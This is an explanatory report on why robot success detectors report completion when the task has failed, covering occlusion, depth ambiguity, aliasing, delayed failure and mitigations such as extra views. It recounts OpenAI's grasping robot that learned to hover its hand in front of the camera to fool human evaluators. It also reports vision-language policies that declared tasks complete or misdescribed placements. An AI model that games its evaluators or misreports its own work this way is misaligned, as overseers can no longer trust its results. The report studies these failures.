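# Why robots report success when the task has failed: hidden objects, look-alike states and failures after the check

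## What does a robot check before it reports a task complete, and how can the check be wrong?

After a robot arm reaches for an object, moves it, lets go and stops, some part of the system has to decide whether the attempt achieved what the instruction asked for. Roboticists call that part a success detector, success checker, verifier or judge. This report uses *completion check* for all of them, whether the decision comes from a rule of a few lines, a trained model or a person. The check can be wrong, and its errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that a single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, and reviewing each one by hand takes a lot of work.

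The policy is the learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene to the moment the attempt stops. The true outcome is what actually happened, whatever the check reports. Measuring a check's errors requires a record of the true outcome. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this record from a physics simulator, which counts a cube as placed in a tray only if the cube is in position, motionless and no longer held by the gripper. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the true outcome by the judgement of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene. For real robots the record usually comes from human labels, which contain mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the 2,197 episodes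 in their collection and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

A check relies on a reading of the scene, meaning the numbers or images that certain sensors supplied at a certain moment. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 such checks, gives the need to infer success from imperfect observations as one reason why a robot's work is harder to verify than mathematics or code. A check can therefore apply its rule correctly and still give the wrong verdict. If a good result and a bad one produce the same reading, any fixed rule that uses only that reading returns the same verdict for both.

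### What each kind of check reads

When a robot is told to place a cup on a plate, the simplest check uses the robot's readings of its own body, called proprioception: joint positions, joint speeds and the distance between the gripper's fingers. *DISF* (2025), a paper on planning grasps, gives a rule based on that distance. After the arm has grasped and lifted an object, the robot commands the gripper to close again, waits one second and measures the opening. An opening above 3 mm counts as a success, because empty fingers would close almost completely. The rule does not depend on force sensors, whose readings drift. For the cup, though, it shows only that something more than 3 mm thick is between the fingers. It can't confirm the placement, because once the fingers open to release the cup, the gripper's readings are the same whether the cup is on the plate or on the floor.

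Some designers therefore use the gripper only to trigger a separate check. In *AGM* (2026), a memory system for robot agents, a closure begins when the gripper opening falls below 0.030 (in normalised units) and ends when it rises above 0.035. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the state from flickering while the fingers press on an object. A closure narrower than 0.008 counts as empty. The system confirms a state once it has held for five frames, and a confirmed grasp or release then starts the verification step. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for robots controlled by language models, similarly advises judging whether a grasp is stable by how the object responds when the arm moves again, because a command to close or an arm at its target position does not by itself establish a stable grasp.

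A simulator checker is a hand-written rule that reads the exact state of a simulated scene, including the object's pose (its position and orientation). Wan and colleagues note that a physics engine reports the pose exactly while cameras can only estimate it, which confines this kind of check to simulation. The check can still be wrong if the rule tests the wrong quantities. Song and colleagues examined a task in which the robot must place an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether both grippers have received the command to open. It doesn't test height or contact. When they sent the open command to a simulated arm holding a computer mouse over the stand, the checker returned success on the next simulation step, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm up. The benchmarks they studied end an episode at the first state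 that passes, so the timing of the check also matters.

In *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025), a simulated object counts as placed when it stays within 10 cm of its goal position for ten consecutive time steps, about one second. Distance and contact are difficult to measure automatically outside a simulator, so for grasps by the real robot, the researchers watched and judged whether the gripper held the object securely.

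A video judge is a model that takes images or video of an attempt and outputs whether the robot did the task. Most are vision-language models, neural networks that take pictures and text and return text. Some judges receive much more of the attempt than others. Navasardyan and colleagues gave the whole clip to models that could take video and 32 evenly spaced frames to those that could not. Guan and colleagues gave most of their judges one final frame and a yes-or-no question. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, wrote criteria into the prompt. For example, "put in" requires that the object touch the container and not the gripper. In their simulated tests, the model also received contact data from the simulator, which shows directly what the object is touching. Their real robot had no such data, so the judge had to work from images. Users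 of video judges typically treat the verdict as the truth, but the best of the thirteen that Navasardyan and colleagues tested reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5.

A human watching video is the most trusted check, but also the most expensive, which limits how often it can be used. Wan and colleagues describe a person's verdict as the label closest to the intended task, and one that can apply to any task. Navasardyan and colleagues report that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to tell them apart with statistical confidence. A person in the room can also walk round the table to look, but a person watching a recording sees only the same pixels as the video judge. If the cup is behind the gripper in every frame, neither can see it.

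Some systems have no separate check, and the model that steers the arm announces when it has finished. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports 800 episodes with such a system, of which 63 failed. In 25 of the failures, the model declared the task complete before the simulated environment had registered a success. In one of these, the model said a cube appeared centred on the target and declared the task done while the gripper still held the bar it had pushed with. The benchmark requires the gripper to be open at the end of that task.

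### False successes and false alarms

A false success is a failed attempt that the check reports as a success, and a false alarm is a successful attempt that it reports as a failure. Many papers use other terms, and the same term can mean different things in different papers. Hu and colleagues use "false positive" for a command that the check wrongly reports as completed, and *RoboReward* (2026), a paper on models that score robot videos, uses it for a failed attempt with too high a score. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines a positive as an attempt in which the policy fails, so a false positive there is a false alarm. "Silent failure" also has two meanings. Song and colleagues use it for a successful attempt marked as failed, and call a false success a "phantom success". Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, uses it for failures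 that the robot logs as successes.

The rates need similar care, because they have different denominators. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, ten fail, and the check passes three of the ten and all ninety good ones. The false successes are then 3% of attempts, 30% of failures and about 3.2% of reported successes. Guan and colleagues write the relation between the first two as

*m* = *b* × *c*,

where *b* is the share of attempts that fail, *c* is the share of those failures that the check passes, and *m* is the share of all attempts that end as false successes. As the policy in their main experiment improved, *m* fell while *c* rose (they applied the formula to one type of failure, a cube still in the gripper's hold). Someone who counts bad outcomes per day of operation would call the monitoring better, and someone who asks how often the check catches a failure would call it worse. Bedi,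 for his part, keeps only the episodes that the robot reported as successes, so his rates describe how far a "success" label deserves trust.

### Four ways the cup can go wrong

The cup and the plate are enough to show the four ordinary causes of a false success.

- The gripper stays between the camera and the plate, so the image cannot show that the cup has slipped and now stands on the table behind it (occlusion, where something blocks the view of what the check needs).
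- The cup hangs in the gripper a few centimetres above the plate, and from the camera's angle it covers the same part of the image as a cup that rests on the plate (depth ambiguity, where points at different distances along one line of sight fall on the same place in the picture).
- The cup's base rests partly on the plate's raised rim, and the tilt is too slight to show up in the images or the joint readings, which match those of a properly seated cup (perceptual aliasing, where two physically different states give the sensors the same or nearly the same reading).
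- The cup stands upright when the check runs, too close to the edge to be stable, and tips over a moment after the gripper lets go (delayed failure).

Real attempts can combine these. *RoboReward* describes a robot video whose final frame shows a toy monkey above a towel, not clearly placed on it. A vision-language model that Google designed for robotics gave the video the top score of five out of five. Nobody is trying to deceive the check in such cases. Guan and colleagues measured a rise in *c* even though they used only the simulator's verdicts, never the video judge's, to choose which attempts the policy learned from.

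### What a false success costs

When a task has several steps, a robot that wrongly judges one step complete goes on to the next. If it is told to put a cup on a plate and then carry the plate to the sink, and it misses the first step without noticing, it sets off with an empty plate. Something similar happens when a policy does no checking between movements. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how policies recover from mistakes, describes a robot that failed to grasp a black bowl but still moved its empty gripper along the usual path towards the plate.

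Hu and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by deliberately making a check wrong with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. In their robots, a planner issues short commands such as "put the mug on the plate", a policy carries them out, and the check decides when the planner takes over again. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At the higher rates, false successes did drastic damage, which the researchers suggest was probably because the planner moved on to a new command before the old one was done. False alarms did moderate harm. These random errors are less harmful than real ones, however, because the researchers chose them independently at each moment. They warn that a real detector that misses a success may keep missing it. False successes may persist too, since a cup hidden behind the gripper stays hidden for as long as the gripper stays there. The 10% result is therefore weak evidence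 that a real check can be wrong one time in ten without harm.

A robot that wrongly reports success also doesn't try again. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Google DeepMind's announcement of a reasoning model for robots, Graesser and Xu (2026) write that success detection lets a robot choose between retrying and moving on to the next stage of its plan. Many manipulation failures are easy to repair if the robot notices them in time, such as when a cup ends up beside the plate but still within reach. In a real-robot run that Hu and colleagues illustrate, the arm misplaced a piece of fruit, recovered and finished the task. If a check had passed the misplaced fruit, the robot would have had no reason to go back.

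Making the check stricter also has a drawback, because each false alarm triggers an unnecessary retry or reset. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for machines, cites an analysis of failure monitors on one simulated benchmark. Even if a monitor caught every failure immediately, the wasted resets would outweigh the benefit once its false-alarm rate passed roughly 2% to 3%. One real monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, gave worse results than leaving the robot alone. A higher rate would be acceptable for a robot whose failures do more damage, such as one carrying a full cup.

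False successes do their longest-lasting damage in training data. Many policies learn by imitating stored episodes, and Bedi points out that the success labels on those episodes usually come from the robot's own check or a script that runs at the end of the attempt. A false success is then stored as a good example, with nothing in the data to show that the movement failed. MimicGen, a system that Wan and colleagues describe, adapts a few human demonstrations into thousands of simulated trials and keeps only those that pass the success check, so every false success it produces goes into the training set. A false alarm does less harm because it only discards a good episode. The problem can be worse in reinforcement learning, where a policy changes so as to earn a higher score. *RoboReward* warns that a score that over-rewards failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

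Li and colleagues compare the effects of a false success across different uses of the check. When the check runs live on the robot, a false success ends one attempt early. When the check decides what to store, the robot reuses the mistake in later tasks. When it supplies the reward, optimisation can amplify the error, and when it scores an evaluation, the published success rate is too high.

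## How can a camera show a success that did not happen?

Two of the four causes, the cup hidden behind the gripper and the cup hanging above the plate, come from the same limitation. A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. An opaque object therefore hides whatever is behind it, and two objects at different distances in the same direction appear at the same point in the image.

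### What an obstruction hides

Imagine a straight line from the lens past the left edge of a robot's finger, and another past the right edge. Nothing that lies between these lines and behind the finger appears in the image. The lines spread apart as they go, so the finger hides more than its own width. If the finger has width *w* and is at distance *d*₁ from the camera, the hidden strip at a greater distance *d*₂ has the width

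*W* = *w* × *d*₂ / *d*₁,

because the triangle from the lens to the finger has the same shape as the triangle from the lens to the strip. A finger 2 cm wide and 40 cm from the camera hides a strip of 2 × 50/40 = 2.5 cm at a distance of 50 cm, which is just enough to cover a 2.5 cm cube. If the finger is only 20 cm from the camera, the strip at 50 cm is 5 cm wide.

*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) documents a camera-tracking error on a real robot. The system corrects a policy's movements using FoundationPose, a program that estimates an object's position and orientation from camera images. In a stacking task, the gripper covered the cube as it closed, and the tracker lost the cube. The bad estimate still passed the system's confidence gate, a threshold that should discard poor estimates. The tracker was guiding the arm, not checking a result, but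 a completion check that took the cube's position from the same tracker would receive the same wrong position, with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

The object a robot is moving can also block the camera's view of the target. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Exploratory and Focused Manipulation with Bimanual Active Perception*, devised ten tasks for a real two-armed robot, several of which involve this problem. In one, the robot sets a cup on a coaster of the same size, and the cup hides the coaster. In others, a box hides the marked area the robot is pushing it into, and a charger hides the socket. They note that such obstructions are becoming more frequent as researchers increasingly mount the main camera on the robot's head instead of beside the table.

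Suppose the camera looks straight down from 60 cm above the coaster, and the cup is 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall. When the cup is standing on the coaster, its rim is 50 cm from the lens and hides a circle 8 × 60/50 = 9.6 cm across. An 8 cm coaster can be up to 0.8 cm off centre and still be completely hidden. If the cup is still 5 cm in the air, the hidden circle grows to 10.7 cm, and the coaster can be up to 1.3 cm off centre. The camera would show a cup that missed the coaster altogether, but it can't confirm that the cup is centred or that the robot has put it down.

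Containers hide their contents from most angles. If the camera looks down at an angle *a* from the horizontal, a wall of height *D* hides the floor behind it for a distance of about *D*/tan(*a*). For a 10 cm wall and an angle of 30 degrees, that is 17.3 cm, so no part of the floor of a box 15 cm across is visible. The far wall hides the table behind the box in the same way. A 3 cm cube that overshoots and comes to rest within about 12 cm of the far wall is also hidden, like a cube inside the box. A judge might conclude that the cube is in the box because it has left the gripper and is no longer visible on the table, and so report success in both cases.

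Some checks treat an obstruction as evidence of success. *MALLVI* (Taji, Mahdinezhad Kashani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses several language and vision models to control a robot arm. One of them, the Reflector, checks an image after each step to determine whether the arm should repeat it. Its prompt defines one object masking another as a success. This is a reasonable clue for a stack of blocks under an overhead camera, since a block resting on another covers it, but a block that the gripper holds above the stack also covers the one below.

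The system still succeeded more often with the Reflector than without it on all eight real-world tasks, each repeated 20 times. For stacking blocks, it succeeded 90% of the time with the Reflector and 60% without it. These rates are for the whole system, so they don't measure how many failed steps the masking rule let through.

What a camera can't see also depends on where it is mounted. A fixed camera beside the table can't see anything behind the arm, the held object or a container. Many judges have only this view. For example, most of the fourteen collections from which Navasardyan and colleagues drew their episodes supply video from one fixed outside camera. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm near the gripper, so the forearm doesn't block it, but the fingers are always close to the lens. A fingertip 2 cm wide and 10 cm from the lens hides a 4 cm width of a table 20 cm from the lens.

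The closed gripper can cover the object the robot is looking for. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) reports this as the biggest cause of failure on one of its test splits. The system had detected the object correctly, but a test based on the wrist camera's image rejected the detection. Retrying didn't help because the system repeated the same prompts and kept missing the object. A blocked view can therefore make a robot reject a correct detection as well as report a false success.

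A wrist camera moves with whatever the gripper is holding, so the object looks the same whether the arm has lifted it 3 cm or 30 cm, or is dragging it along the table. Only the background changes. A close-up of a cup between two fingers may be good evidence of a grasp, but it gives little information about where the cup is.

### Why a hovering cup can look like a placed one

Depth ambiguity needs no obstruction at all. Suppose that a camera looks down at an angle *a* from the horizontal, and that a cup hovers at a height *h* above the table. The line of sight through the cup's base continues past the cup and meets the table farther away. Measured from the spot directly beneath the cup, the line meets the table at a distance of

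*s* = *h* / tan(*a*).

When a camera looks down at 30 degrees below horizontal, a cup hovering 3 cm above the table appears in the same place in the image as a cup standing on the table 5.2 cm behind it. If there is a plate at that spot, the hovering cup appears to be on the plate.

The cup's size in the image is a weak clue. The hovering cup is nearer to the camera by *h*/sin(*a*), which is 6 cm in this example. If the standing cup would be 80 cm from the lens, the hovering cup is 74 cm away and looks about 8% larger. That difference is hard to use without knowing the cup's exact size. A gap between the cup and its shadow is a better clue, if the lighting casts a shadow and the gripper doesn't cover it.

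The shift gets smaller as the camera moves higher. At 60 degrees it is 1.7 cm, and for a camera directly overhead it is zero, so a cup hovering over the plate and a cup standing on it have the same position in the image. An overhead camera shows very well where the cup is across the table, but again only the cup's size in the image changes with its height. If the camera is 100 cm above the table, a cup 3 cm up looks about 3% larger. Towards the edge of the image the lines of sight slant a little, so a cup raised 3 cm and 20 cm to one side also shifts outwards, but only by 0.6 cm.

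The simulator checker that Song and colleagues examined, which ignores height, has the same flaw without any camera.

A camera at table height clearly shows a gap between the cup and the plate, but a cup in front of the plate and a cup behind it can appear in the same place in the image. No single viewpoint shows every error, so choosing one for a check also determines which errors the check will miss.

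### The grasp that OpenAI's evaluators saw

The best-known case of this kind comes from a simulated robot that learned from human judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents the method, which the company developed with DeepMind's safety team. The robot starts by moving at random, and from time to time a person watches two short clips of it and chooses the one closer to the goal. The method uses these choices, rather than a hand-written rule for success, to fit a reward function, which scores behaviour. The policy then changes to earn a higher score, and the person compares new clips. With about 900 such choices, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip.

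Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper from the same year, give the details. The clips lasted one or two seconds. The contractors who judged them had read a description of the task in one or two sentences, and took three to five seconds over an average comparison. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total scores that the reward function gives to two clips, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first clip at

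exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Fitting the function to the choices raises the score of whatever people tend to pick.

OpenAI used the method to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. From the camera's viewpoint, a hand in front of an object looks much the same as a hand around it. Presumably the evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasps, so the reward function scored those clips higher and training moved the policy towards them.

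OpenAI describes such policies as ones that "trick the evaluators", but the result doesn't imply any intent. Training adjusted the policy towards a higher score, and the score depended on what people saw from one position. From there, hovering in front of an object could look like grasping it, so training reinforced the false grasp. It probably also mattered that hovering is easier than grasping, so a policy is likely to find the false grasp first.

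Christiano and colleagues allow for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. That covers careless mistakes, which can favour either clip, but a misleading view pushes every evaluator towards the same wrong answer, so collecting more answers doesn't average the mistake away. The method also selects the pairs of clips on which its several reward models disagree most for people to compare. If all the models had come to score the false grasp highly, the method would have been unlikely to select clips of it again.

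To solve the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could easily estimate depth. Before that, the evaluators could see the hand but could not tell that it was nearer to the camera than the object. OpenAI says that the lines dealt with this problem, but it gives no error rates from before or after. Marks on a table help a viewer judge positions on the table, but the viewer still has to work out whether the gripper is at table level. At a camera angle of 30 degrees, for example, a gripper 3 cm above the table appears over a mark 5.2 cm behind it.

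### Errors that remain with several views

More recent systems often supply several views at once, but similar mistakes still happen. In *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model steers a simulated robot arm. At each turn it receives an overall view of the scene and two close-ups of where the gripper is working. The researchers examined three failed episodes from an evaluation of 200. In one, the model lost track of which bowl it should move. In the other two, it made judgements about position that the images contradicted.

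In the first of these, the robot had to grasp a pudding box. Before closing the gripper, the model judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of the box, but the side view from the same turn shows the box offset from the fingers. The gripper closed on nothing, and the model recognised this at the next turn. It then made similar grasps and retries until the episode reached its 50-turn limit. The wrong judgement did not lead to a false report of success because an empty gripper is easy to see once it has closed.

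In the other episode, the robot was placing a bowl on a plate. The model described the bowl as centred and supported, then released it. The bowl ended up towards the edge of the plate, and the task did not count as a success under the simulator's rule. The model had new images after the release, including one from the side, but it still described the placement as centred and complete. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to insufficient checking of the final position, and say that the model they used, Gemini 3.7 Flash, still combines several views imperfectly.

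These three chosen episodes illustrate the error but can't show how common it is. The bowl still matters for the design of checks, because the robot had already let go of the object and looked from more than one side, both of which one would recommend.

Navasardyan and colleagues give an example from a real robot, a UR5 industrial arm. In the first camera's view, the gripper seems to be holding some grapes, but the second and third cameras show the grapes still on the table. The video judge had all three views and still classified the attempt as a success. The failure was not staged, since the UR5 attempts in their collection come from a learned policy that made its own mistakes.

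### Moving the gripper out of the way

The simplest way to fix a blocked view is to move the gripper away before taking the picture, but the direction matters. In the example of the finger and the cube, moving the finger 2 cm sideways is enough, because the hidden strip then shifts 2.5 cm at the cube's distance and uncovers the cube. Moving the finger towards the camera hides more. An arm that lifts straight up under an overhead camera therefore makes the view worse until it swings aside.

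*Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) includes an experiment in which a real robot learned to open a drawer by finding how far to extend its hand to grasp the handle before pulling back. A learned model scored one camera image from the attempted grasp and another from after the arm had retracted, and the sum was the reward for that trial. The seven best of the 20 trials in each round determined where the next round would search. The first image can look right even if the fingers have missed the handle, but the second shows whether the drawer is open.

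The researchers also used software to remove the hand from the image and fill in the background behind it. Reward functions that learned from these images did better than those that learned from the raw ones. The technique is risky for a completion check, because the software has to guess what is behind the hand and the check may depend on what is there. Once the hand has moved away, the camera can record what it was hiding.

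Withdrawing the gripper also reduces depth ambiguity, because a cup that nothing is holding must rest on something, which leaves only a few possible heights. Cups at different heights can still look alike. If the plate's surface is 2 cm above the table and the camera points 30 degrees below horizontal, a cup on the plate has the same position in the image as a cup on the table 3.5 cm farther back.

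The main drawback of withdrawing the gripper is that it happens after the release. If the robot has let go of the cup in the wrong place, a clear view of the result lets it try again but can't prevent the fall. Withdrawal also adds time to every attempt, even successful ones. It can't be used to check a grasp, because the gripper has to stay in place. For that, the robot can move its arm and watch the object, as *LLM4Robot-Bench* advises. Zhang and colleagues' system stores a short lift as this test for cans and bottles. The OpenAI robot and the arm with the grapes would both have failed this test, because the object would have stayed behind when the hand rose.

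A check can sometimes avoid the hidden spot by looking for a different effect of the action. When a robot turns on a stove, its gripper covers the knob. Zhang and colleagues' system drew up instructions from a demonstration, and the first version counted movement of the knob as success. GPT-5.5, the language model that wrote the instructions, rejected this condition when it reviewed them in a separate role. The final version requires a visible sign that the stove is on. With these instructions, the simulated robot turned on the stove in all ten trials.

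### Adding a view from another direction

A single image shows which line of sight the cup lies on, but not how far along that line it is. A second camera in a different place gives a second line, and the cup is where the two lines cross.

Two cameras facing different directions can show that the hovering cup is not on the table. In this example, one camera looks north and the other east, both tilted 30 degrees below horizontal, and the cup is 3 cm above the table. In the north-facing camera, the cup appears in the same place as a cup standing on the table 5.2 cm farther north. In the east-facing camera, it appears in the same place as one standing 5.2 cm farther east. These two positions on the table are 7.3 cm apart, and one cup can't stand in both, so the cup is not on the table. If it were, both cameras would indicate the same position.

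The size of this disagreement depends on the angle between the cameras. If *φ* is that angle as measured from above, and both cameras look down equally steeply, the two apparent positions are

2 × *s* × sin(*φ*/2)

apart. For *s* = 5.2 cm and cameras 10 degrees apart this comes to 0.9 cm, and an error of that size might also come from a camera that someone has knocked slightly out of place. At 90 degrees it is 7.3 cm, and at 180 degrees it is 10.4 cm. A second camera right beside the first is therefore worth little. An overhead camera and one at table height also make a good pair, since one shows where the cup is across the table and the other shows how high it is.

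Zhang and colleagues built this into their system. It scores possible viewpoints by how much of the gripper and the object they show, subtracts points for views that repeat the same direction, and requires the two close-ups to be at right angles horizontally. Misalignment is then visible along two independent directions. One of their illustrations shows a bowl that appears aligned with its target in one close-up and clearly offset in the other. For placing a bowl on a plate, the system's instructions also include a picture of an off-centre bowl, as a warning that looking aligned in one view does not prove the bowl is centred.

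The software renders these close-ups from a point cloud, a set of measured points on the surfaces in the scene. The robot completed 75.6% of its tasks with the simulator's own point cloud, 71.1% with one from several simulated depth cameras, and 68.9% with one that a neural network reconstructed from ordinary images. The method therefore still works with imperfect measurements, but a rendered view can't contain a surface that no camera has recorded. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Recovering the View* that generated views in general are only as good as the reconstruction, which is worst where objects hide much of the scene.

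A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, so a single view can distinguish a hovering cup from a standing one, but it can't show what is behind an obstruction. See-through and shiny surfaces can also cause errors. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, the height of the target point could be wrong on surfaces such as a glass plate or a polished stove. In the real-robot tests of *Object-Centric Residual RL*, the software once identified a reflection in the table as the cube, and that error also passed the confidence gate.

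Someone has to install a second camera, measure its position and keep it from moving. The gripper may block both views, and a camera at table height can't see into a box. Some pairs of outcomes look the same from every direction, so no number of cameras can distinguish them. The grapes example also shows that a video judge may receive the decisive view and still give the wrong answer, so the benefit of a second camera for these judges has to be measured.

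### Moving the camera

If a fixed camera is badly placed, a robot with a movable camera can look from somewhere else. Three studies from 2026 tested robots that do this while they work. They measured how often the robots completed their tasks, but not whether completion checks became more accurate.

*EgoReveal* (Kurihara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) used two real arms, one to carry a camera and one to grasp. At the start, an obstacle hid part of the target, a soft toy or a towel. The camera arm learned from 100 episodes recorded by people who wore smart glasses and moved around to get a clear view. Under a separate rule, the view counted as good enough, and the search ended, when the share of the image occupied by the target stopped changing. The other arm then tried to grasp the object and lift it.

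The robot succeeded in 85% of attempts with the toy, compared with 35% for the same grasping policy with a fixed camera, and in 90% with the towel, compared with 45%. With obstacles not seen in training, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts and the fixed-camera version in 30%. The fixed-camera version often mistook points on the obstacle for points on the target. When the researchers replaced the robot's stopping rule with a fixed waiting time, its success rate fell to 55% for the toy, 70% for the towel and 50% for the new obstacles.

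A completion check could use a similar rule to decide when to take its picture. But the area can stop changing for other reasons, such as the camera arm stopping while part of the target is still hidden. The rule also needs a reference picture of the target and relies on matching colours, so a change in lighting can cause errors. Kurihara and colleagues did not test completely hidden targets or obstructions that appear after the grasping arm starts to move.

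He and colleagues had whichever arm was idle carry the camera, which requires no extra hardware on a robot that already has two arms with wrist cameras. They trained policies on three sets of demonstrations that differed in what the moving camera showed, and gave each policy 30 trials. The policies for hanging a cup on a rack succeeded in 23.3% of trials when the camera showed neither the rack nor the working gripper, 76.7% when it showed where the cup should go, and 90% when it also showed the gripper. The success rates for hitting a nail were 6.7%, 26.7% and 43.3%, in the same order.

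The last step in this comparison matters more for policies than for checks. He and colleagues suggest that a policy needs to see the gripper to know how to correct its movement, but a check may well work better with the gripper out of view. In their cup-and-coaster task, many failures happened because the policy did not find an angle that showed the coaster past the cup.

Luo and colleagues studied obstructions that appear during the work, such as a person's hand in front of the lens. Their simulated robot had two arms for handling objects and a third that held its only camera. It had to perform five tasks, including stacking blocks and putting something away in a drawer. The researchers placed an obstacle between the camera and the object the robot needed to see at that moment. The obstacle stayed in place, so the robot had to move the camera to see the object again. In one condition, obstacles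 appeared at the start and at two fixed stages of the task. In another, they appeared at the start and up to six more times at unpredictable moments.

They measured the effect of the camera's movement by taking the share of the target visible past the obstacle and subtracting the share that would have been visible at the same moment if the camera had stayed where it was when the obstacle appeared. Both values refer to the same state of the scene, so the difference is due to the camera and not to movement of the object. The table gives the results in per cent for their own policy, A-FAR, and three others.

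| Policy | Success, no obstacles | Success, obstacles at fixed stages | Success, obstacles at unpredictable moments | Visibility gained, unpredictable moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 19.1 |
| π0.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 34.4 |
| ManiFlow | 45.7 | 60.7 | 15.0 | 28.6 |
| A-FAR | 50.0 | 69.7 | 20.3 | 34.8 |

All four policies did better with obstacles at fixed stages than with none, probably because the researchers had trained them only on demonstrations with such obstacles. Seeing the target again did not ensure success. π0.5 and A-FAR both regained about a third of the target's visibility, but π0.5 completed only 4% of its tasks, against 20.3% for A-FAR. No policy managed to stack the blocks under unpredictable obstacles, although A-FAR regained 33.5% of the visibility there.

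The researchers also tried three tasks on a real robot with a camera on a separate arm. With obstacles at fixed stages, A-FAR succeeded in an average of 73.3% of trials, while the best of the other policies succeeded in 43.3%. Each combination of policy, task and condition had only ten trials, so a single trial changes a task's success rate by ten percentage points.

For a completion check, the visibility gain is arguably more relevant than the success rates. A check has to see the result but not act on it, so a camera movement that didn't help π0.5 might still have revealed a misplaced block. None of these studies tested that. The approach of He and colleagues also needs a free arm to hold the camera, which a robot carrying a tray with both hands doesn't have.

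## How can two different physical outcomes look the same?

A robot may have to push a peg into a hole that grips it only over the last millimetre. If the peg stops one millimetre short, it rests loosely in the hole and will come out at a touch. Even with a clear view from both the side and above, cameras may record the same images as they would of a properly seated peg.

This is perceptual aliasing. Let *s* be the physical state of the scene and *h*(*s*) the reading that a check receives when the scene is in that state. Two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ are aliased if

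*h*(*s*₁) = *h*(*s*₂).

Aliasing causes an error when *s*₁ is a success and *s*₂ is a failure, because the check gives both the same verdict. The cup hovering over a plate is a special case, because a better viewpoint changes *h* enough to separate the two states. For the peg, there may be no such viewpoint.

Sensor readings contain noise, so even two pictures of the same peg differ slightly. In practice, two states are aliased if their readings differ no more than repeated readings of a single state do.

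### Pegs, bulbs and grasps

Many of these outcomes look the same because they differ by only a small distance. If an image 1,000 pixels wide covers 80 cm of table, each pixel covers 0.8 mm, so a peg that is one millimetre too high appears about one pixel too high. If a light bulb's thread advances 3.6 mm per turn, the last quarter turn lowers the bulb by only 0.9 mm. Because the bulb is round, its outline also stays the same as it turns. A tight bulb and one that is a quarter turn loose therefore look almost the same in a picture, although the loose one may not light.

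Sometimes the difference isn't in the shape of the scene at all. To lift a 300 g cup by friction, two fingers must each press with a force of at least

*F* = *m* × *g* / (2 × *μ*),

where *m* is the mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. With *μ* = 0.3, this comes to 4.9 newtons. If the cup is rigid and 8 cm wide, the fingers stop 8 cm apart whether they press with 1 newton or 10. The pictures and the gripper opening are then the same for a cup that the robot holds and a cup that it only touches.

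### The origin of the idea

The term comes from research on reinforcement learning. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied a program that moves coloured blocks. It can point two markers at objects, and it receives only 20 bits of information, most of them about the marked objects. Different arrangements of blocks can produce the same 20 bits if the markers point at similar parts of them.

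Whitehead and Ballard showed the effect on learning with a row of seven states that leads to a goal. A state's value falls with its distance from the goal. When they gave the third and sixth states the same internal reading, the learner estimated one value for both, somewhere between the two true values. That estimate was too high for the third state, so the learner learned to step back from the fourth state instead of going on. Even when it started with the best possible policy, it moved away from that policy and never settled on another.

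In their model, the reading depends on both the state of the world, *s*, and the configuration of the sensors, *c*, so *h*(*s*) becomes *h*(*s*, *c*). Their solution was a program that also learns where to point its markers. Moving a camera to see past an obstruction is the same kind of solution, and it works only if some available *c* gives different readings for the two states.

Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, describes a robot that can only see forwards. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which its current image doesn't show. Chrisman's program learns a model that predicts how the world changes and uses it to keep track of things that are out of view.

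### The smallest error any check can make

Aliasing sets a lower limit on the error of every check that uses a particular reading. Suppose that a reading *r* occurs in a successful attempt with probability P(*r*, success) and in a failed one with probability P(*r*, failure). A check that accepts *r* is wrong in the failed attempts, which adds P(*r*, failure) to its error. A check that rejects *r* adds P(*r*, success) instead. The best check chooses the smaller of the two for each reading, so for any check

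error ≥ Σ min( P(*r*, success), P(*r*, failure) ),

where the sum runs over all readings. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help. If the check accepts *r* with probability *q*, its error on that reading is a weighted average of the two values, and an average can't be lower than the smaller one.

If a robot attempts 100 peg insertions and seats 80 pegs properly, five of the other 20 might visibly stick out while 15 look identical to the seated ones.

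| Reading | Peg seated | Peg not seated |
|---|---|---|
| Looks seated | 80 | 15 |
| Sticks out | 0 | 5 |

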